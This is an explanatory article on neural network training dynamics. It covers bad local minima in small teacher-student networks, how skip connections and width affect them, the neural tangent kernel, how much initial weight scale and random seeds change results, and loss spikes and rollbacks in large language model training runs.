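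The more units there are to compensate, the less each has to adjust, so one would expect bad minima to be more common in larger networks of this kind. Huang and colleagues found that 0.9% of runs ended in a bad minimum when teacher and student had 6 units each, 33% when they had 10 and 95% when they had 20. With one extra student unit, the share was below 0.1% for a teacher with 8 units, but 51% for one with 19. A fixed number of extra units therefore protects less as the teacher gets larger.

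Huang and colleagues also constrained the student's weight vectors to stay perpendicular and of fixed length, which makes compensation impossible. The distinct loss levels disappeared, as the explanation predicts. But with 17 units no run learned the teacher at all, so removing these traps was not enough to make training work.

Noise in SGD does not help the student escape a local minimum either if the learning rate is small. Huang and colleagues show that SGD follows the same path as noiseless training in the limit of many inputs and small steps. The activation function matters more. Leaky ReLUs, which let a little of the negative signal through, produced the same wrong-way units, but the local minima in a few runs with a smooth S-shaped activation had none.

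### Why extra units help, and when they do not

Rumelhart and colleagues guessed in 1986 that extra connections would open paths around the barriers. One can now say more precisely when this happens. Take Fukumizu and Amari's way of widening a network, in which two copies of a hidden unit divide its outgoing weight in shares λ and 1 − λ. The copies can now move apart. If the incoming weights of one copy change by (1 − λ)·δ and those of the other by −λ·δ, the effects cancel to first order, and the loss changes by about

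½ · λ(1 − λ) · δᵀHδ.

The matrix H, which Ding, Li and Sun (2026) call the inner Hessian in *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks*, measures how the loss responds when the copies spread out in different directions. If δᵀHδ is positive for some directions and negative for others, the loss can always be lowered, and the old minimum becomes a set of saddles. If it is positive for every direction, shares between 0 and 1 give local minima and shares outside that range give saddles. Ding and colleagues prove that, in networks with one hidden layer and smooth units, splitting a unit at an ordinary local minimum always produces either saddles only or a mixture of saddles and minima. Splitting at a saddle produces only saddles.

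Widening a network usually adds ways out of bad local minima, but it may not eliminate them all. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, adding one unit to the student network removed the minima with a single wrong-way unit. Minima with two or more wrong-way units could still occur, but these were new arrangements involving the added unit, not copies of the old minima.

Some bad local minima remain however much the network is widened. Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues proved this in *Removing Spurious Minima for Planar Features by Skip Connections* (October 2026), with substantial help from AI, and checked the proof in Lean, a proof-checking language. Their teacher network has two inputs and three ReLU units, whose weight vectors point at angles of 0°, 150° and 240°. For every student network with three or more units, the loss has a bad local minimum. They first found one for a three-unit student,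 then showed that one of the student's units can be split into any number of copies and the point remains a local minimum. An even smaller network may have no such minima. For a student and teacher with two units each, *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) proves that every local minimum with non-zero weights is global, as long as the angle between the teacher's units is below a threshold.

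Zimmermann and colleagues prove that such a minimum exists, but not how many random starts end in one. They also prove that at any stationary point of this problem, the units of a plain student with positive output weights point in at most six distinct directions, whatever its width. In a student of width 1,000, many units therefore have to line up whether the run succeeds or fails, so the construction's requirement that 998 of them point in the same direction does not by itself make such a minimum unlikely. Only an experiment like Huang and colleagues' could show how often runs fail.

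### What a skip connection changes

The same theorists found that a small change to the network removes these minima. They let the student learn a linear skip connection, which adds a weighted sum b·x of the inputs directly to the output. Skip connections in a ResNet instead go around one block at a time.

The reason it works is that

ReLU(z) = |z|/2 + z/2.

A unit that points the wrong way outputs ReLU(−z) = |z|/2 − z/2. The |z|/2 term is correct, and only the linear term is wrong. In the 17-unit student, the other units had to tilt their weight vectors to supply the missing z, and did so imperfectly. A skip connection can supply z exactly, which makes the wrong-way unit as good as the right one and brings the loss to zero.

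Without the skip connection, the loss is a term measuring the error in the |z| parts plus an eighth of the squared distance between the sum of the student's weight vectors and the sum of the teacher's. Training has to reduce both terms with the same weights, and a compromise between them can be a bad minimum. The skip connection fits the linear part, so the second term no longer constrains the hidden units.

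Zimmermann and colleagues prove that no bad local minima with non-negative output weights then remain if the student is at least as wide as the teacher, the teacher's output weights are positive, and its weight vectors lie in a plane. This does not cover a teacher with 17 perpendicular units, though they conjecture that the restriction to a plane is unnecessary. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that gradient descent converges, and its method of proof does not extend to deeper networks. It still gives the third view in the dispute a clear example of how a change in design can remove a trap that no amount of extra width would remove.

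### Why very wide networks behave like convex problems

Theorists can guarantee success for extremely wide networks. Consider a network with n hidden units whose output is

f(x) = (1/√n) · Σ aⱼ · ReLU(wⱼ·x), summed over the n units.

The aⱼ are output weights of size about 1. If every wⱼ moves a distance s in a helpful direction, the output changes by about n · s/√n = √n·s. So each wⱼ has to move only about 1/√n to change the output by 1. With 100 units that is 0.1, and with 10,000 it is 0.01, about 1% of the size of a typical starting weight.

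When the weights move so little, the output is almost a straight-line function of them:

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + ∇f(x; w₀)·(w − w₀).

The squared error of a function that is linear in its weights is convex, so in this limit the network trains like a convex problem. It becomes a kernel method, with the fixed similarity function

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; w₀)·∇f(x′; w₀),

which theorists call the neural tangent kernel. With very small steps, the error eᵢ on training example i changes at a rate proportional to −Σ K(xᵢ, xⱼ)·eⱼ, summed over all the examples j. If the matrix of kernel values is positive definite, every pattern of errors shrinks exponentially, and the training loss goes to zero from practically any random start.

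The existence of bad minima at any width does not contradict this guarantee. The guarantee concerns the solutions that training finds close to a random start, for a very wide network and a fixed set of examples. Bad minima can exist elsewhere among the possible weights without affecting it.

Under the conditions of this guarantee, the network no longer learns features. The hidden units respond to inputs almost as they did before training, and training only finds a good combination of random features. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, call this the lazy regime and note that networks in practice often operate far from it. In the opposite, rich regime, the hidden units adapt to the task, which can greatly reduce the number of examples needed. Learned features were the defenders' main reason for preferring networks to kernel machines, so a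 proof that requires features to stay nearly fixed explains little of the networks' success.

Dividing the output by n instead of √n gives a different limit. Each unit then has to move by about 1 to change the output by 1, so the features do change. Huang and colleagues cite theorems that, under certain conditions, training still reaches the global minimum in this limit. These theorems apply to infinitely wide networks, however, and give little indication of how wide a real network has to be.

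### How far the small models speak for large ones

On this evidence, the critics were right that bad minima can trap most runs when a network is barely large enough for its task. The case that they seriously harm large networks is much weaker, partly because nobody knows how to apply the condition "barely large enough" to a language model, since text has no teacher network with a known number of units. If the number of surplus units grows in proportion to the difficulty of the task, bad minima may be rare, but if it stays at one or two, Huang and colleagues' figures suggest that they become more common.

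Bad local minima may also become less harmful as networks grow. A student that always gave the average output of the 17-unit teacher would have a loss of about 2.9, and the trap with one wrong-way unit adds only about 0.03, or 1% of that. With 1,000 units, the same rough calculation gives an added loss of 0.0005, compared with 170 for the student that always gives the average. A larger network may have more wrong-way units, but each adds less loss because more of the other units compensate for it. Most runs could then end in local minima that are bad by the strict definition but almost as good as the best solution. This would fit the shrinking spread of losses that Choromanska and colleagues measured.

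There is little direct evidence from realistic networks. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) argues that experiments are needed to check for bad minima, because the theorems rest on special assumptions. It reports experiments on networks that learn to solve equations from physics, with ten Adam runs and ten gradient descent runs for each combination of objective and network size. No run got stuck in a bad minimum, even with layers only five units wide. Gradient descent ended at a slightly higher objective value than Adam, probably because it stalled where the objective was nearly flat. Small networks are therefore not always trapped, and the 17-unit student may be an unusually hard case.

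This kind of test cannot be run on the largest models, because a language model's training run ends when the planned amount of text runs out, and nobody sees where the weights would settle. Ruling out bad minima also would not prove that training succeeds. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of models that have no bad local minima, under a condition on the size of the weights, but in which very flat saddle points can still make some targets hard to learn.

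## How much the starting weights and the random seed change the result

A network that avoids every bad local minimum can still reach a different solution each time someone trains it. How much this matters depends on whether the scale of the starting weights or the random seed changed between runs. The developer chooses the scale, while the seed sets the weights' particular values and, in most experiments, the order of the training data. Kolen and Pollack's runs failed mostly at large scales, which a developer can avoid, but nobody can know in advance whether a seed is good.

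### Starting at the wrong scale

Das and colleagues tested what happens when the starting weights have a different scale from the one the variance-preserving formulas give. They trained ResNet-9, a nine-layer image network with batch normalisation, on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. They drew the starting weights of a unit with n inputs from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ/√n, and tried 25 values of σ from 0.1 to 2.5. The usual rule for ReLU networks corresponds to a σ of about 1.4. They used ten seeds for each combination of scale, training method and batch size, and trained 6,250 networks in all.

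With a learning rate of 0.001 and a batch size of 128, plain SGD fitted at least 99.5% of the training images at every scale, but its test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest, a spread of 26.5 points before rounding. With the same learning rate, the spread was 4.3 points for Adam, 4.7 for AdamW and 4.0 for Muon.

The random draw mattered far less. Among SGD runs with the same scale, the standard deviation of test accuracy across seeds was less than one point.

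A learning rate of 0.001 is low for SGD, and Das and colleagues chose it to expose the effect. They also tried other settings. The table gives test accuracy in percent at five of the scales, with a batch size of 128:

| Method and learning rate | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 | σ = 1.8 | σ = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, 0.001 | 85.0 | 72.7 | 67.5 | 62.0 | 58.6 |
| SGD, 0.01 | 88.1 | 82.8 | 75.6 | 67.8 | 64.3 |
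| SGD, 0.1 | 84.1 | 85.3 | 84.8 | 81.7 | 77.2 |
| SGD, 0.01, with a penalty on large weights | 88.6 | 88.7 | 88.4 | 88.4 | 88.4 |
| Adam, 0.001 | 86.9 | 87.9 | 87.6 | 86.1 | 84.5 |

Raising the learning rate reduced the spread, and adding the penalty removed nearly all of what remained. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 did not help. SGD at the low learning rate still had a spread of about 26 points, although this test used only one seed.

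A standard, well-tuned SGD recipe removed the spread between the two ends of the range, reaching 94.2% at both. The recipe combined a learning rate of 0.1 with momentum, weight decay and randomly shifted and mirrored images. Das and colleagues tested it only at those two scales.

The same recipe did much worse with a batch size of 16. Some seeds nearly diverged in the first pass and had not fully recovered after 200 passes. At the smallest scale of starting weights, accuracy averaged 86.5%, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points between seeds. The result now depended on the random seed and hardly at all on the scale. Das and colleagues expect that warm-up would fix this.

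Networks of 56 and 110 layers failed differently. With the low learning rate and large starting weights, they did not even fit the training images. At these depths, the scale of the starting weights affects whether training works at all, which is the problem the variance formulas were meant to solve.

### How the effect of the start wears off

Das and colleagues describe training as forgetting its start when the result stops depending on it. They explain the process with the two-weight network. If the steps are infinitely small and e is the error, w1 changes at the rate −e·w2 and w2 at the rate −e·w1. The squares w1² and w2² then both change at the rate −2e·w1·w2, so the difference

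D = w1² − w2²

stays the same throughout training.

The starting weights (2, 0.25) and (1, 0.5) both give an output of 0.5. If the target is 1, training from the first pair ends at about (2.04, 0.49) and training from the second at about (1.20, 0.83). Both endpoints have zero loss, but the curvature, w1² + w2², is about 4.4 at the first and 2.1 at the second. The starting weights determine which minimum the run reaches, and training for longer does not change it.

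Steps of ordinary size make D shrink. Working out one step of gradient descent gives

D ← (1 − η²e²) · D

so with an error of 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.1, each step removes a quarter of one percent of D. With a learning rate of 0.001, it removes 10,000 times less. The shrinking also stops when the error reaches zero. This is why a network can fit its training data and still depend on its start.

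In mini-batch training, the gradient remains noisy, so some of the shrinking continues. Das and colleagues estimate its total effect as η²K/b, where K is the number of steps and b the batch size. For their SGD runs without a penalty, this quantity predicts the spread fairly well:

| Learning rate | Batch size | Passes through the data | η²K/b | Spread in test accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
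| 0.001 | 128 | 300 | 0.0007 | 26.5 |
| 0.001 | 128 | 5,000 | 0.01 | about 26 |
| 0.001 | 16 | 5,000 | 0.8 | 21.9 |
| 0.01 | 16 | 300 | 4.7 | 9.7 |
| 0.1 | 128 | 300 | 7.3 | 8.1 |

These values don't account for the gradual decrease in the learning rate during the shorter runs, and each of the middle three rows comes from a single seed. The third row has almost 17 times as many steps as the fourth but a much larger spread, because the spread depends on the square of the learning rate.

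A penalty of strength λ on large weights works faster. It shrinks both weights by a fraction ηλ at every step, and so shrinks D by a fraction of about 2ηλ, whether or not any error remains. At a learning rate of 0.01 and a batch size of 128, a penalty of 0.001 would leave about 15% of D after 300 passes, and one of 0.005 would leave less than 0.01%. In the experiments, the spread was 17.4 points with the first penalty and 0.9 with the second.

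The account is less convincing for Adam. Das and colleagues show that adaptive methods change D at a rate proportional to η, not η², which is much faster. But this change can increase D. In the two-weight network, an idealised Adam would raise both weights by equal amounts. Starting from (2, 0.25), it would end near (2.20, 0.45), and D would rise from 3.9 to 4.7.

Batch normalisation may be another reason for Adam's advantage. Multiplying a normalised layer's weights by c leaves its output unchanged but divides their gradients by c, so a step of plain SGD becomes c² times smaller relative to the weights. Raising the scale from 0.1 to 2.5, a factor of 25, therefore makes the first SGD steps 625 times smaller relative to the weights. Adam's steps do not depend on the size of the gradients, so they become only 25 times smaller. When the weights change very little relative to their size, the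 network stays close to the lazy regime, in which it fits the data with nearly random features. That would explain why training accuracy is near-perfect but test accuracy is poor, though the calculation leaves out the output layer, which is not normalised.

Das and colleagues offer their formulas as a way to organise the results, and prove them only for linear networks. The practical lesson depends less on the theory, since developers of large models use Adam or Muon with weight decay, and both the optimiser and the weight decay reduce the effect of a wrong initial scale.

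### A start built to give a bad result

Researchers can also create bad starting weights deliberately. In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* (2019), Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas first trained image networks on randomly chosen labels, so that the networks had to memorise every picture. They then trained the networks from those weights on the correct labels, using plain SGD. The networks fitted the correct labels perfectly but did much worse on new images than networks trained from a random start.

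Liu and colleagues found that SGD can reach a poor solution from a bad start, so its noise is not enough to steer training to a good solution from every starting point. The training loss alone cannot distinguish the good solution from the poor one, since it is practically zero in both cases. But the bad start stopped mattering when they added the usual regularisation, such as weight decay and altered copies of the images.

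Random starting weights are very unlikely to resemble those of a network that has memorised thousands of wrong labels. Like the training sets that critics built in the 1980s and 1990s, the example proves that failure is possible but doesn't show how often it happens. The result for large starting weights is more worrying in practice, because a simple programming mistake could produce them.

### How much the seed changes a language model's loss

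Most people who use a language model's training recipe don't change the scale of the starting weights, so for them the seed is the main source of variation. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, measured this variation for a model with 300 million weights, trained repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens. Across five runs for each condition, the standard deviation of the final loss on new text was 0.0076 when only the starting weights changed, 0.0072 when only the data order changed, and 0.0082 when both did.

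The differences in loss between seeds are small. According to the curve Kim and colleagues fitted to their results, doubling this model's size lowers the loss by about 0.09, more than ten times the standard deviation between seeds.

The three figures are also surprisingly similar. If the starting weights and the data order had independent effects that added up, changing both would give a standard deviation of about 0.0105. Five runs are too few to rule that out, since an estimate from so few runs can easily be off by a third. But earlier work suggests that the effects don't add up. Summers and Dinneen reported in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) that changing a single bit of the starting weights made networks differ about as much as changing every source of randomness in the run. Training amplifies any small difference until the runs are as different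 as they will get. Kolen and Pollack mapped the same sensitivity, but here all the runs end at nearly the same loss.

In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten seeds each, on about 300 billion tokens per run. The seed changed both the starting weights and how the text was divided into batches. In 48 of the 50 runs, accuracy on multiple-choice tests was consistent with the other runs of the same size.

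Training also followed a similar course. At regular intervals, van der Wal and colleagues tested how much information about grammar and meaning a simple classifier could extract from the models' internal activations. The amount rose at about the same stage in every run. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) used some of the same models to find which texts moved the weights most directly towards their final values. This effect was stronger for literature early in training and for scientific text later, and the pattern was broadly the same whether the starting weights or the data order changed.

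The two exceptions, both among the ten largest models, had spikes in training loss and sudden drops in test accuracy. Their weight statistics began to differ from those of the other runs long before the accuracy fell. However, van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to predict a run's final accuracy reliably from such statistics, which is too late to save much computation.

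Two failures in ten runs would be a high rate for a developer who can do only one. But they are weak evidence that larger models fail more often. If two failures occurred at random among the 50 runs, both would be at the largest size about 4% of the time, and at the same size, whichever it was, about 18% of the time.

### Why equal losses can hide different answers

Models with different seeds agree much less on individual questions than their accuracy suggests. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

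κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

which is 1 for identical answers and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. Between models that differed only in their seed, κ was about 0.5 at the end of training. On questions with four options, where chance agreement is about 25%, this means that two models chose the same answer about 63% of the time.

Two models can have equal losses and still give different answers. For example, on two questions with two possible answers each, model A might give the right answer a probability of 0.9 on the first and 0.4 on the second, while model B does the reverse. Both have an average loss of 0.51 and get one question right, but they disagree on both questions.

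Averaging the two models' log-probabilities gives the right answer a probability of 0.71 on each question, so the combined model gets both right, with a loss of only 0.34. Combining the models would have changed nothing if they had made the same errors.

Kim and colleagues combined three of their 300-million-weight models and got a loss below 3.43, the lowest they predicted for any single model trained on the same data, however large. Varying only the starting weights or only the data order gave most of the benefit. One explanation they cite is that text often contains several clues to the same answer, and each model happens to learn different ones.

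The averaging works on the models' outputs but not on their weights. When Kim and colleagues averaged the weights of separately trained models, the result scored close to random guessing on standard tests. So although the models are about equally good, they sit in different parts of a loss surface that is still plainly non-convex.

Test scores vary more than the loss but less than individual answers. The loss is an average over millions of tokens and changes only slightly when probabilities change slightly, whereas a multiple-choice score counts correct answers to perhaps a thousand questions, and a slight change in probability can flip an answer. Suppose that on 200 of 1,000 questions only one of two equally good models is right, and chance decides which. The gap between their scores then has a standard deviation of about 14 questions, or 1.4 percentage points, so a gap of nearly 3 points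 would not be unusual.

Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, reports that results vary by 2 to 4% with the random starting weights or the shuffling of the data, for models with 1.3 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens. Many published improvements at this scale are no larger.

Some of this variation has little to do with the seed. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained ten models of about a billion weights with different starts and ten with different data orders. The test scores that varied most between seeds also varied most from one saved copy to the next within a single run. On one science test, a single model's scores spanned 1.7 points over its last 30 saved copies, so stopping slightly earlier or later would have given a different score with the same seed. Heineman and colleagues recommend averaging over several saved copies, which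 takes far less computation than training again.

### Where the seed still decides the outcome

Seeds matter most when the effect under study is small. Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026), in *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, retested a technique that trains a language model on artificial sequences of nested brackets before training it on real text. In an earlier experiment, based on a single run, a model with a billion weights appeared to need 33% less training text with this technique. The retest covered six languages, four kinds of bracket sequence, two ways of splitting text into tokens and three seeds.

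For the smallest models, the technique helped with every seed in 20 of the 48 combinations and hurt with every seed in 6. In the remaining 22, it helped with some seeds and hurt with others. The results were best in English, where it helped with every seed in seven of eight combinations, so chance alone does not explain the original finding. For the other languages, though, a single run would often have given the wrong answer.

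The measure of benefit probably makes the variation look larger. It counts how much earlier a model reached the ordinary model's final loss. Loss falls very slowly late in training, so a tiny difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in the amount of training text. The models were also trained on far less text than commercial ones. Neither point makes the single-run comparison reliable, because the original claim used the same measure and similarly short training.

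Fine-tuning, which continues the training of an existing model on a narrower task, can be much less stable when the new dataset is small. Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, 2,100 times for *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020). On small datasets, many runs diverged partway through. The random starting weights of the new output layer and the order of the data contributed about equally to the variation in the results.

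Part of this variation came from a flawed fine-tuning procedure. In *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (2021), Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow traced the failed runs to vanishing gradients. They made fine-tuning much more reliable by using a smaller learning rate, warm-up and longer training. Even runs with the same training loss still differed somewhat in how well they performed on new data.

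The remaining variation can be large on examples unlike the training data. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2020), McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy on ordinary test sentences ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%. On pairs in which the subject and object were swapped, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", it ranged from 0% to 66%. The training data seldom required the models to use word order, so whether they did depended on the seed.

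In reinforcement learning, small differences between runs also affect the training data, because the model learns from its own attempts and an early success or failure changes what it tries next. For *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained simulated robots ten times with one algorithm, changing only the random seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average results differed so much that they seemed to come from two different algorithms. Those networks began with random behaviour, so the result may overstate the problem for language models, which can often solve some of the tasks before reinforcement learning begins.

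The result can also depend on the seed when a skill appears suddenly during training. Allen-Zhu notes that a model may learn a three-step reasoning task only after very long training if its data contain one-step and three-step examples but no two-step ones. The timing is hard to predict and sensitive to chance. The two-weight network has a simple version of the same problem, since a run that starts close to the saddle takes much longer to escape. If every run stops after the same number of updates, only some will have learned the skill.

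### What remains of the critics' claim

The dependence on starting weights that Vapnik complained about is no longer a serious problem for the loss of a language model trained with a tuned recipe. The seed usually matters much less than the size of the model, and a developer with an ordinary seed has little to gain from looking for a better one.

The complaint is still justified when someone departs from the tuned training recipe, has little data, or cares more about individual predictions than average accuracy. A hospital that replaced one model with another trained from a different seed could get the same overall accuracy but different advice for many patients.

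Kolen and Pollack were also right to worry about checking other researchers' results, but publishing the starting weights, as they asked, is not enough, because repeating a run from the same weights cannot show whether the result was lucky. Riazhskykh and colleagues instead ask for several runs with different seeds, at least for some of a study's experiments.

Repeating training with different seeds is affordable for small models but not for the largest, which developers normally train once. The largest models in the earlier collections of repeated runs that van der Wal and colleagues list have 7 billion weights and were trained with ten seeds. Estimates of how much the seed matters for models hundreds of times larger are therefore extrapolations, and the two failed runs at 410 million weights are a reason to treat these estimates with caution.

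## Whether training stays stable as models grow

Developers usually train their largest models only once, so their main concern is whether that run finishes. The main danger is a loss spike, a sudden jump in the training loss that may reverse by itself or ruin the run. Spikes occurred in the training of two early large models, Google's PaLM and Meta's OPT (both 2022). *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) recounts how developers responded by going back to an earlier checkpoint or skipping the batches around the spike. PaLM's developers also replayed the same batches from different checkpoints, and the spikes did not return, so the spikes must depend on the state of the weights and not only on bad text.

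Choromanska and colleagues found that larger networks end training with more consistent losses. Even so, a run can be very hard to keep going before it reaches a predictable loss.

### Forty rollbacks in one training run

*K2-Horizon* describes such trouble in far more detail, because its developers logged and analysed even the stretches of training they threw away.

To count spikes in the same way for all six models, they measured how far each step's loss lay above its recent level:

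z = (loss − m) / (1.4826 · MAD)

Here m is the median loss over a window covering the latest 1% of the run. MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance between the loss and its running median in that window. The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation if the noise follows a bell curve. A few extreme steps hardly move a median, so a spike has little effect on the baseline used to detect it. A spike begins when z exceeds 5 and ends once z has stayed below 2 for three steps. In one example, the loss jumped from 0.89 to 1.07 for a single step. This small rise gave a z of about 15 because ordinary fluctuations were only about 0.012.

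The developers used this detector to analyse the runs. During training of the largest model, a simpler program checked the recent losses every half hour and returned the run to a checkpoint if ten losses in a row were above 0.97 and at least one was above 1.2. The developers saved checkpoints about every 250 steps. They call a return to the latest checkpoint a restart and a return to an earlier one a rollback. In both cases, the steps after the checkpoint have no effect on the final model.

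| Model (weights) | Spikes in the final history | Spikes on discarded branches | Rollbacks | Rollbacks per trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion | 65 | 2 | 3 | 0.6 |
| 3.7 billion | 225 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 7 billion | 403 | 106 | 43 | 2.0 |
| 32 billion | 100 | 5 | 13 | 0.6 |
| 36 billion | 30 | 3 | 5 | 0.2 |
| 375 billion, first phase | 83 | 184 | 29 | 4.1 |
| 375 billion, second phase | 71 | 38 | 11 | 1.4 |

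Training the 375-billion-parameter model required 40 rollbacks, 35 of them after a spike. In the first phase of training, 69% of the spikes occurred on discarded branches. That share is partly due to a few points in training where spikes recurred when the run replayed the same steps, since each recurrence was counted separately.

Most spikes were brief, and half of those in the final history of the first phase lasted four steps or fewer. But at step 84,114, on a branch the developers later discarded, the loss rose from about 0.9 to 5.4 and stayed above 2 for 151 steps. The developers resumed from step 82,001, and training passed step 84,114 without trouble.

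The worst instability came near the end of the first phase, when the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18 around step 199,555. The run was resumed from step 199,500 ten times. Six of those attempts reached step 199,538, and five of the six spiked there again. Training got past this point only after a return to step 196,000. The run failed again near step 200,520 and resumed from step 200,500 more than forty times before a rollback to step 200,000 got it through. The developers deliberately put no limit on retries in the monitoring program, so that repeated failures would point an engineer to the bad checkpoint.

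Restarting from further back slightly changed the path the weights took to the same point in training, which was enough to avoid the spike, much as with PaLM. In smaller models, Chen and colleagues also found that skipping the batches that set off a short spike and restoring the optimiser's earlier state only delayed the problem, as another spike followed soon after. When they left out the 0.2% of tokens with the highest loss, the visible spikes disappeared but the model learned less well.

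An early warning of spikes would save computation, and the length of the gradient is the obvious signal to try. *K2-Horizon* tested it and found a clear signal only in the last ten steps before a spike. In that window, each standard deviation of extra length (on a logarithmic scale) multiplied the odds of a spike by 1.9 in the first phase and 1.8 in the second. The longer gradients may already be part of the spike. They would also make a poor alarm, because fewer than one step in 750 began a spike in the first phase, so even with doubled odds, well over 99% of alarms would be false.

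Predicting which designs will fail seems easier than predicting when a good design's loss will spike. *Residual Koopman Spectral Profiling for Predicting and Preventing Transformer Training Instability* (2026) describes a measurement, taken before training, of roughly how much of the signal passes from layer to layer at nearly constant size. In tests on small models with different kinds of normalisation, the measurement ranked a run that later diverged as more likely to diverge than one that did not 99.5% of the time, compared with 76% for counting loss spikes in the first 500 steps. The tests used a simple memory task, so they are weak evidence about language models.

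### Is it the size?

In the table, instability does not rise steadily with model size. The 7-billion model had more than three times as many rollbacks as the 32-billion one, although both were trained on the same batches at every step. Its learning rate was twice as high, but that alone does not seem to explain the difference, because the 3.7-billion model had an even higher rate and only one rollback.

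The 375-billion-parameter model had the most rollbacks per token, but it also used different data and larger batches than the other models. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a small router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks (the experts). The 36-billion-parameter model also has experts, and it was among the most stable. One run of each kind is not enough to separate the effects of size, data, batch size and architecture.

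The learning-rate schedule probably affects whether spikes continue throughout training. Five of the models kept their peak learning rate until the end of this stage of training, and between 43% and 67% of their spikes fell in the first 40% of a run or phase, compared with the 40% expected if spikes were spread evenly. The 0.9-billion-parameter model's learning rate gradually fell, and 91% of its spikes came in the first 40%. The developers suggest that the constant rate caused the spikes to continue, but the only model in the family available for comparison is this much smaller one.

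The largest model's next stage, which lowered the learning rate and lasted 57,000 steps, only partly supports them. Its spikes were few and mostly mild, and none of its three rollbacks went back more than 1,249 steps. But it had about as many rollbacks per step as the second phase.

The final results were much more regular than the runs. The four models with 3.7 to 36 billion weights trained on the same 22 trillion tokens, and their loss curves nearly coincide when each is divided by its final loss. This rescaling forces the ends of the curves to agree, but not the rest. The 7-billion-weight model, one of the four, had 43 rollbacks, one of which threw away 22,124 steps, or 2% of the run. It still followed almost the same curve as the model with one rollback.

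That is good evidence that an unstable run can have a predictable result, but the curves show only the steps that the developers kept, which exclude the worst deviations. A smooth loss can also hide other problems. In the next stage of training, the 3.7-billion-parameter model's scores on two standard tests had fallen by about 28 and 15 percentage points at one checkpoint, with no spike in the loss. Both scores had recovered by the next checkpoint.

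### Steps that become too long

The simplest explanation for a spike is that a step was too long for the curvature, as in the two-weight network. That alone does not explain why a run would fail after 200,000 good steps. Farid measured several curvatures 5% to 14% above the limit in a small transformer and concluded that exceeding the limit does not by itself signal divergence.

Gao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanism Study of Delayed Loss Spikes in Batch-Normalized Linear Models*, offer one answer to the question of timing. With normalisation, the length of the weight vector w has no effect on the output. The model learns a direction, through w, and a separate output scale α. Suppose w already points almost the right way and s is the value that α should reach. A simplified calculation then shows that one step of gradient descent multiplies the remaining angle by about

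1 − η · α · s / |w|².

Early in training α is small, and the angle shrinks. As α grows towards s, the factor that multiplies the angle at each step can fall below −1, and after that each step overshoots by more than the one before. If s = 1 and η/|w|² = 3, the factor is 0.7 when α = 0.1, but −1.4 when α = 0.8. The loss has already fallen most of the way by then, so the spike comes late in a run that had looked healthy.

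This kind of spike also ends by itself. The gradient is at right angles to w, so every step makes w longer, and the big steps during a spike lengthen it a lot. Since |w|² is in the denominator, this growth brings the factor back into the safe range. Gao and colleagues prove versions of both the delay and the recovery for linear regression under special conditions. They present this as one possible mechanism, not a general explanation of spikes in neural networks.

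Adam can also take steps that are too long, because it divides each step by an estimate of the gradient's usual size, and that estimate lags behind. Suppose a weight's gradient has long been tiny and then becomes a thousand times larger. With β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, the average in the numerator catches up within a few dozen steps, but the average of squares in the denominator takes thousands. In the meantime, Adam's steps grow to about 6.6 times their normal length. With β₂ = 0.95, they grow to only about 1.1 times. *K2-Horizon* lists this lag among the causes of spikes that earlier research had suggested, but all its models used β₂ = 0.95, so the lag in this simple form is unlikely to explain their spikes.

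### Attention scores and query-key normalisation

Other explanations involve particular parts of the transformer. Attention gives each token a query and a key, which are lists of d numbers, and scores a pair of tokens by

query · key / √d.

It then turns a token's scores into shares that add up to 1, by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Scores of 2 and 1 give shares of 73% and 27%. If the weights that produce the queries and keys all triple, the scores grow ninefold, to 18 and 9, and the shares become 99.99% and 0.01%. A small change in the weights can then change which token gets nearly all the attention.

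Query-key normalisation prevents this by giving every query and key a fixed length before the multiplication. If the d numbers in each query and key have a root mean square of 1, that length is √d and no score can exceed √d, or about 11 when d is 128. Networks often learn an extra scale factor, which can raise this limit. Chen and colleagues used query-key normalisation in all their experiments so that they could study a different source of spikes, the output layer.

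### Rounding error in the output layer

The output layer computes a score zᵢ for every token i in the vocabulary. The probability of token i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(zⱼ), summed over the whole vocabulary.

Chen and colleagues found that a slow drift of all the scores together preceded especially expensive failures, even though adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. In these failures, which they call time-bomb spikes, a run looks healthy for most of training, then its loss starts to climb and never recovers.

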